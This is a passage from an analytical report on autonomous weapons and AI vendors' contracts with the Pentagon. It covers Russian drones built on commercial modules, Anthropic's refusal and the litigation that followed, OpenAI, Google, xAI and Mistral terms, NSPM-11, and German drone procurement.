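The physical evidence is much better than for the 2024 test, though it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the module inside each. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the reporters' article, so that drone's autonomy is partly inferred from similar drones. The missing antennas and radio silence show that no pilot was flying it, but a drone with a fixed aim point would also be silent. The list of target types suggests that the software made a choice.

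If the investigators are right, the choice was limited because a person had already picked the petrol station, leaving a much smaller area to search than the hypothetical drone B's seven square kilometres. Under the Pentagon's directive, Russia could argue that the operator had selected a specific group of targets, the tanks at one station, and that the weapon was only semi-autonomous. The UN expert group's wording makes that argument harder because it covers a weapon that receives a class of targets and determines which of them to hit, and the code reportedly contained such classes.

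The deaths also had causes other than the software's choice of target. A person sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and the drone then failed to clear a building. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building or called off the attack, but might also have hit the tanks and killed more people. The case is good evidence that some Russian weapons no longer need a person to trigger the strike, but weaker evidence that this change caused the deaths.

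Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, along with plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Savanevskyi thinks that decoys sometimes help, but that developers can retrain a model quickly.

### Commercial parts and the limits of refusal

Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but Russia put it in a weapon. Nvidia recognised its product in the reporters' photographs. It told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, and that it did not design them for military use. It added that many resellers offer used modules and that it can't track products after selling them.

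The modules are cheap, starting at $249, and hard to control. US export controls cover the much larger AI chips in data centres but not these modules. Ukrainian investigators have linked them to four families of Russian weapons, including the V2U loitering munition, an upgraded Shahed attack drone and the S-71M cruise missile. The Insider reports that the Nvidia module in the missile had a factory date of March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted exports to Russia. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

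A company like Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer but has little control over how its products are used. The same computer can guide a warehouse robot or a Molniya drone, and only the software and the warhead differ. Nvidia could try to make each module connect to the company before it works, but that would inconvenience every legitimate buyer, and a drone has to work without any connection. Russian engineers could also switch to another maker's board, possibly a slower one. Neither Nvidia nor its competitors can prevent full autonomy by refusing to sell small computers to armies.

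The maker of a complete weapon has more power to refuse because it decides what the software does. If The Fourth Law declined to add autonomous target selection, its customers would have to write and test that feature themselves. But they could buy the computer and camera elsewhere, and Ukraine has many engineers who know how to combine them, so a refusal would probably delay the weapon rather than prevent it.

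Combat footage may be harder to replace than hardware. A recognition program needs many images of tanks and trucks taken from drones, in bad light and partly hidden by trees. Ukraine's defence ministry controls a large collection of this footage. More than 100 companies already train their models in the Brave1 Dataroom, the ministry's joint project with Palantir, according to dev.ua. The ministry could give access only to companies that require a person to fire the weapon, which would affect far more products than one company's refusal. This would not restrain Russia, which has its own footage.

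### What keeps the pilot in place

Kokhanovskyy wants to give his weapons more autonomy than Ukraine allows. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The interceptors have a human trigger because Ukraine requires one, and he thinks the rules should change. When journalists asked whether he would like such a system to run with full autonomy, he replied that he would like that very much, 24 Kanal reports.

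An army's own doubts can have the same effect. The head of Ark Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground robots, says that AI is not yet as reliable as armed forces want. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems regiment told journalists that his side does not use drones that choose and hit targets without an operator. Doubts about reliability will fade if the software improves, and Savanevskyi already claims that good detection systems recognise objects much better than people do. He had forecast full autonomy by the end of 2026, but declined to comment when LB.ua asked whether that forecast still held.

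Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that the human role means much even now. He told UNITED24 Media that a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He is probably right about someone who approves a long list of software suggestions. His objection applies less to the pilot in NPR's account, who found the car himself and told the drone to follow it.

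Ukraine's official position is that humans should keep making the decision. Tsvok says in the Ministry of Defence's *Defense AI Center A1* that the country is not pursuing fully autonomous combat systems, and he told AP that the aim was not "100% autonomy". But he has also said that AI systems may eventually overtake people, who would then only slow the process down. Other officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Neither The Fourth Law nor Kokhanovskyy has published a commitment that would oblige them to keep the pilot if the ministry loosens the rules.

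## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon?

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from defence work. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic remove these two limits from its terms, but it does not seem to have ordered an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that present models are too unreliable to run such weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently. In August 2026 a court in California struck down one of the two legal orders against the company. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, so the company is still excluded.

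The litigation put private emails, contract terms and sworn statements on the public record, so this is by far the best-documented refusal by any vendor.

### Limits that existed only on paper

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies largely on facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military than for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem at the time, and gave the company a Top Secret facility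 clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. If an officer had connected Claude to an armed drone, the company would probably never have known.

The dispute started in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

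### What each side wanted

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael called the company's guardrails "just not workable" in emails quoted by The Next Web (2026). He also wrote that his department draws no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, apparently because Amodei had suggested one. An exception for defensive weapons might have let Claude help shoot down missiles, the task for which full autonomy has been used longest and is best justified.

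Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

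Two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose its own contractors. He offered to help it move to another supplier but would not give up the two limits. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

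Hegseth later accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That fairly describes a ban that both sides know about in advance, because nobody has to consult the company during a battle. But Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, the company probably meant the offer as flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a software company's permission,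 so the offer made the limit look more like a veto than a flat ban would have.

Scientific American reports that an Anthropic executive alarmed the Pentagon by asking the software company Palantir whether US forces had used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The question worsened the dispute, though Anthropic denied that the executive meant to express disapproval. Amodei also told the Pentagon, before it took action against the company, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

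### Removing a limit or ordering a weapon

The Pentagon's public statements about autonomous weapons were inconsistent. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This rules out very little, because a commander launching a drone into a search area is also human involvement.

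Michael was franker in an interview with Pirate Wires, where he did not deny that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons and still does. His example was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, partly in space, that he said would have about 90 seconds to see, target and shoot a missile. The Republic reports that he also had swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles in mind, and that he wanted a partner who would "work with me on autonomous". Golden Dome is a good argument for firing at missiles automatically, but not for letting a drone swarm choose targets on the ground.

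The Pentagon probably asked Anthropic to remove a limit because it expected to want autonomous weapons later. None of the published emails or court findings describes an order for Claude to select targets in a particular weapon. Amodei also said that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make such systems reliable. That help would have been useful if the Pentagon had been in a hurry to put Claude in a weapon, although it may have seen the offer as a way of stalling.

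If Anthropic had accepted all lawful uses, it would have had no contractual ground to object if the Pentagon later built a fully autonomous weapon around Claude. US policy requires reviews of such weapons but does not ban them, so a limit to lawful uses would not have excluded them.

The two sides came close to a deal on weapons. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, citing a source familiar with the talks, describes earlier Pentagon drafts that promised not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but added qualifiers such as "as appropriate". On the morning of 27 February, Anthropic heard that Hegseth's team would make a major concession. That afternoon it learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans, and the deal fell apart. If this account is right, the talks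 finally failed over surveillance rather than autonomous weapons.

Under one compromise, Claude would have stayed in data centres, not in the weapons themselves, and would have combined intelligence before an operation without making the decision to kill. Anthropic rejected this because it considered the boundary between the cloud and the battlefield "less a wall and more of a gradient", according to Hvylya, citing the Atlantic. The objection was sound, since a model in a data centre can still direct drones. OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement hours after Anthropic refused.

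### Why Amodei said no

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would apply however reliable the model was. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the proper oversight and guardrails they need "don't exist today".

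Amodei refused to supply the current Claude for fully autonomous weapons, but his refusal would lapse once the models were reliable and the guardrails existed. A later version of Claude could in principle meet those conditions. The Red Cross, by contrast, objects on principle and wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however good the technology becomes.

Amodei did not publicly name a standard that a model would have to meet, such as a maximum rate of wrong identifications in trials run by the Pentagon. Without one, Anthropic alone would have decided when the limit ended, so the Pentagon had some reason to treat a temporary restriction as an indefinite one. Some of Anthropic's other statements also sound more like objections of principle. The company told the California court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei called for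 "bright red lines" on AI abuses by democracies in a January 2026 essay.

The reliability argument is strong for a product like Claude, because large language models can produce answers their makers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Even Palmer Luckey of Anduril bases his case for autonomous weapons on narrower software. He and Amodei disagree about who should set the limits, but they could probably agree that the model behind a chatbot should not pick targets today.

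The scope of Anthropic's limit is less clear. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. A weapon with a human on the loop, who supervises it and can intervene, might fall outside that definition, although it counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" in the usage policy doesn't make clear whether the limit covers such a weapon.

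### The punishment

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no firm doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as advertising.

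The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers were unaffected. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products. It also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

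Civilian agencies followed Trump's order within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. The housing finance regulator announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

Anthropic stood to lose far more than the Pentagon contract. The company told the California court that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the two-year contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

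The actual loss is much harder to establish. Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue grew in spring 2026, but Lin gave them little weight because on 26 March she had suspended the measures at issue in her case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has since claimed the blacklisting cost it billions in lost business. There seems to be no public breakdown of that figure.

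The government kept talking to Anthropic after calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

### Two laws and two rulings

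Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2-1 |
| Main reason | Retaliation for speech, with no evidence of planned sabotage | Anthropic's training of Claude counts as manipulating it |
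| Position in early December 2026 | Designation blocked | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

Lin based much of her ruling on how little evidence the government had. Its entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that a deployed model is static and that each new version goes through the Pentagon's own tests. The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining rationale was a loss of trust, which Michael attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

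The Northern District of California held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Judge Lin noted that the private talks had stayed respectful and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. But Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei published anything about their meeting, which weakens the timing as evidence of retaliation. The government's posts are better evidence, since they attack the company's "arrogance" and ideology and announce penalties that reach far beyond the Pentagon's own systems.

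Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. That uncertainty is a good reason to change vendors, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do, but it does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

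The D.C. Circuit appeals court took a different approach in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter under the act. He had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", but called the manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

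The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that for the majority it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

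The majority was reasonably concerned that a model that refuses an order at the wrong moment could get soldiers killed, whatever its maker intended. But its argument from training would apply to practically every AI lab, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The argument also fits the dispute poorly. Lin found that the ban on autonomous warfare, which Anthropic refused to drop, was purely contractual, so Anthropic had not shown that it could enforce the ban through the model. The majority's stronger point was that the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it could rely on Claude there.

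On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

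Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. As of early December, the court does not seem to have announced a decision.

### The price for other vendors

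A vendor that rejects a Pentagon contract term now risks losing other business as well as the contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may be able to use the 2018 act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to the uncertainty this creates for contractors. The designation bars other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. A similar designation would be especially harmful to a firm that sells autonomy software to weapons makers, because it could lose most of its American customers at once.

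Anthropic could withstand the losses better than most companies because it has a large civilian business. A drone maker that sells mainly to the Pentagon would have much less other revenue, and probably less money for two simultaneous lawsuits against the government. Fear of a designation may be enough to make such a company accept the clause, and the public would never hear about it.

Anthropic was unusually vulnerable in other ways. The military already relied on Claude, and the company wanted a limit on every use of it. Google withdrew only from one drone swarm contest in February, and it does not seem to have been publicly punished. A weapons maker can also leave out a search-and-attack mode without restricting how the customer uses the rest of the product. Publicity probably also made the consequences for Anthropic worse, if Lin is right about the government's motives. A vendor that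 declines quietly, before the customer depends on its product, might lose only the sale.

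## Which contract terms keep a human decision, and who can enforce them?

Few published contract terms would stop a customer from removing the human decision to fire. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon restricts the use of its models in autonomous weapons, but only where the law or the Pentagon's own rules already require human control. Google's reported terms are weaker, xAI accepted all lawful uses, and Mistral leaves decisions about use to its customers. A buyer can write a firmer requirement for human control into a weapon's specification and test for it, but can also drop it. Germany's parliament attached conditions to a large drone purchase in February 2026, but according to press reports they concerned only money.

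### Who would notice a breach

A limit on autonomy can come from the seller, the buyer or the state that oversees either of them. Sellers attach usage policies to their products or negotiate a prohibition into a particular contract. Some contracts refer to existing law or policy instead. A buyer can require a human approval step in the technical specification, a parliament can make funding depend on such a step, and an exporting state can restrict who receives the weapon.

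| Term | Who can detect a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's usage policy | The vendor, if it can see how the customer uses the product | The vendor suspends or ends the service |
| Negotiated red line | The vendor, with the same difficulty | The vendor ends the contract or sues |
| Reference to law or policy | Mainly the customer's own lawyers and inspectors | Internal discipline, and possibly an end to the contract |
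| Buyer's technical requirement | The buyer's testers | The buyer rejects the weapon or withholds payment |
| Parliament's condition | Members of parliament, if the ministry reports honestly | Parliament withholds the next payment |
| Export or resale limit | The exporting state, often only after someone recovers the weapon | Penalties, or no further licences |

A customer that breaks a usage policy or a red line also holds the records that would reveal the breach. The vendor has to trust the customer or find a technical way to monitor the customer's use. Anthropic had no way to do this, so its limits on Claude depended entirely on the Pentagon's good faith.

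A technical requirement for human approval is easier to enforce because only the vendor might break it, and the buyer can detect a breach on a test range. But the buyer sets the requirement, so an army that later wants full autonomy can order a version without the approval step.

A parliament can restrain its own army because it controls the budget. Export and resale limits restrict who gets a weapon but have little effect on how autonomous it is. They also work badly for small components, as the Nvidia modules in Russian drones show.

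### The Pentagon's standard term

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a product for any lawful purpose, without extra limits from the vendor.

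The department had not released the standard language when a law firm described the memorandum on LexBlog, and the language still seems not to be public. The order's scope is also unclear. A subscription to a language model is plainly an AI service, but a drone with onboard recognition software is a product, and the memorandum does not specify which rule applies to it.

Other parts of the memorandum may affect weapons makers more. Programme managers must insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for another company to replace a component without the main contractor's help. If a drone maker puts the approval step in one module, the customer could hire someone else to replace that module. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is one such requirement, though the memorandum doesn't mention it and it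 has its own waiver procedure.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of his priority projects, Agent Network, would use AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The models that AI labs sell to the department could therefore be involved in strikes much more directly than a chatbot that summarises reports.

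In March 2026 the General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for much of the US government, proposed a similar clause. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, would have overridden vendors' safety policies. According to another firm, Jenner & Block, the June draft dropped both the licence and a ban on systems that refuse requests because of a vendor's policy, and it limited use to the work defined in each contract. That limit is a useful model for vendors. A contract to translate documents, for example, does not have to prohibit autonomous weapons, because it does not license any use in weapons.

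### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines. The contract language on the same page is narrower. It permits "all lawful purposes", but provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

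The contract adds two exceptions that the red line doesn't have. One comes from the word "independently", which may exempt any operation in which a person approved the general plan. If an officer accepted a model's plan for 40 drones to destroy any launchers in a valley, the department could argue that the officer directed the weapons and the model only assisted.

The second exception matters more because the prohibition applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. If the drones had passed the department's review, its lawyers could conclude that no policy required further human control and that the clause did not apply.

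The clause therefore mostly repeats the department's own rules. It does add a consequence for breaking them, because OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department violated the terms. But it gives OpenAI no power over uses that department policy allows.

On 2 March the two sides added a more specific paragraph on surveillance, which prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the service. The announcement contains no new wording on weapons. A comparable sentence on weapons would have prohibited the model from selecting or engaging a target that no person had approved, regardless of department policy.

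OpenAI's practical controls are stronger than its contract clause. It runs the models on cloud servers and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and classifiers that check how people use the models. It can update the classifiers, and its staff with security clearances work alongside the government. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could notice a prohibited request and block it. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract does not provide. However, a model in a data centre can send instructions to drones.

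### If the policy changes

OpenAI claims that even if the government weakened its laws or policies on autonomous weapons, its contract would still require use of its models to meet the standards in force when the parties signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that this appears to be wrong, based on the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law.

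The published wording supports the view that the contract's human-control term isn't tied to the old policy. The contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. A lawyer who wanted to preserve the old policy would normally add words such as "as in force on the date of this agreement". OpenAI has published only what it calls the relevant language, so another clause might contain those words, but the company would have had good reason to publish it.

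Suppose an OpenAI model directs several copies of the hypothetical drone B, which hunts for vehicles over an area, and a new directive abolishes the senior review such weapons normally need. If the clause follows current policy, OpenAI's contract no longer requires the review either. If OpenAI is right that the old policy still applies, the department must still hold the review. Neither reading requires a person to approve each vehicle as a target, because the 2023 policy never did.

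A clause that follows government policy can also become stricter if that policy does. If a future administration required a person to approve every strike, OpenAI's clause would prohibit strikes without that approval, which it now allows.

The policy is likely to change. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update President Trump ordered in June could radically change the American approach. A waiver could have a similar effect in a single case. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the department to tell congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, with details in a classified annex if necessary. The summary mentions no notice to vendors, so a company whose clause depends on the directive might not learn that the department had waived it.

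### Google, xAI and Mistral

Google's terms are known only through a leak to The Information from a person familiar with the deal. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify them. Under the reported terms, the system may be used for "any lawful government purpose" but "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

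Google's clause goes further than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly includes target selection. It would cover a model that picks targets for a weapon even if some other program flew the drone. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and a court might treat it as a hope rather than an obligation. The contract also leaves open how much oversight is "appropriate", and since Google has no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", the Pentagon would decide that in practice.

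Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to the same report. This is probably the most important difference between the two agreements, because OpenAI kept control of its filters. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company provides access to its commercial models on standard terms and remains committed to human oversight of autonomous weapons. The spokesperson repeated the word "appropriate" without explaining it.

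Many governments rely on the word "appropriate". The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites "appropriate" human oversight in a 2024 British defence ministry policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. These phrases let commanders adapt to different situations, which is reasonable in a general policy. But if a vendor copies one into a contract, the customer can decide what the limit means.

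xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard a few days before the deadline Hegseth gave Anthropic. A defence official confirmed the deal to Axios, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The contract is not public, so xAI may have obtained some qualification, but there is no sign that it asked for one. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and describes the purpose of all eight as "lawful operational use". The shared phrase doesn't show that all eight accepted the same terms.

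Mistral, the French AI lab, has rejected the idea of limiting how customers use its AI. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on 28 May, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy to decide than a technology supplier. Mistral gets 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from defence and has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces.

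Mensch did accept one responsibility, choosing whom Mistral works with. That choice comes before a sale and leaves the company little to enforce afterwards. He promised customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation", and AFP notes that manufacturers could build Mistral's smaller models into drones. Mistral could therefore supply part of a fully autonomous weapon without contradicting anything it has said. Its position at least makes clear that the buyer will have to provide any human control over firing.

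### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, made the Pentagon's preference policy for all US national security agencies. Summaries differ on what happens to a company that resists. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), writing before it had the official text, described an "authority" to end contracts, while the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reads the memorandum as requiring agencies to end them.

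The text supports the stricter reading. Under the memorandum, agency heads "shall direct" the termination, "to the maximum extent permissible by law", of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The duty also covers contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can end a contract for default, which means blaming the company for failing to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

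An agency still has a good deal of discretion. It must decide that the company has shown a repeated pattern, so one refusal should not be enough. It may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, if its head reports each one to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. A company whose product the government badly needs could therefore keep its contract for some time.

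The Council on Foreign Relations describes the offence as repeatedly limiting government use of a technology, which is slightly broader than the text. The memorandum's policies require agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The policies do not include an "any lawful use" rule. A drone maker that never built a search-and-attack mode has not disabled anything, and a lab that declines to sign a contract has not interfered with a deployed system, though an agency determined to punish the lab might argue otherwise.

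The rule on changing a deployed model is also stricter than some summaries suggest. The White House's own summary describes a ban on disabling or modifying systems without prior approval, but the memorandum tells agencies to make sure that companies lack the capability to do so. The memorandum's words about knowledge and approval may apply only to modifying a system, in which case a company must not be able to block or degrade one even with permission. If they also apply to blocking and degrading, the government could approve a filter that blocks some requests.

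This matters a great deal for OpenAI because its best protection in the agreement is its ability to update classifiers and block requests, and on the stricter reading agencies should not allow that. The Pentagon could reply that it approved the safety stack when it signed the contract, but OpenAI would probably still need approval if it later added a classifier that blocked a new kind of targeting request. Even ending the contract over a breach could look like preventing use. Neither side seems to have announced any change to the agreement since June.

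The memorandum orders agencies to secure these guarantees "through contractual clauses or other means". It does not directly bind vendors, so a company's duties depend on its contract. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system could meet that definition if a person supervised it without approving any target.

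### Germany's drone contracts

Some buyers write a human decision into their requirements. Britain asks for humans in the loop in its call to industry for the Digital Targeting Web, and Ukraine's defence ministry reportedly requires a person to verify targets in the last stage of an attack. In both cases the ministry checks the product and can refuse to buy it. Either ministry can also make exceptions, as Ukraine apparently did when it tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea.

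Germany's purchase of loitering munitions seemed to give parliament a chance to set such a rule. On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved orders of about €270 million each from Helsing and its Berlin competitor Stark Defence. Helsing would supply 4,300 HX-2 drones and Stark 2,200 Virtus drones, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. The committee attached a binding resolution (*Maßgabebeschluss*).

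The reported conditions cover spending and parliamentary oversight. The committee capped spending at €1 billion per company, down from earlier ceilings of €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to DroneXL (2026). The defence ministry must report on its spending and return to parliament for approval. In their proposal, the lawmakers said that without parliamentary control there was a risk of long-term commitments worth billions. None of these accounts includes a condition about who approves a strike. The full resolution does not seem to be public, so it could contain one, but a rule on human control would have been newsworthy.

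Accounts differ on when parliament gets its next vote. DroneXL reports that the ministry needs new approval once the combined total passes €2 billion. Großwald reports that each further release of money needs approval, and StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy* also mentions a report to parliament before further purchases. At the prices in the first order, €1 billion spent on each drone would buy about 16,000 HX-2s and 8,000 Virtus drones. If DroneXL is right, the army could therefore buy about 24,000 drones before parliament had another chance to ask about the human trigger.

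Parliament controls the next payment, so it could demand, for example, that no drone in the programme can attack a target without an operator's approval. The ministry would have to show that the drones met this condition, and parliament could withhold the money if they did not. In February the public argument was about the investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, the cost, and whether the drones could hit their targets. Stark's drones had missed in all four attempts during trials the previous October.

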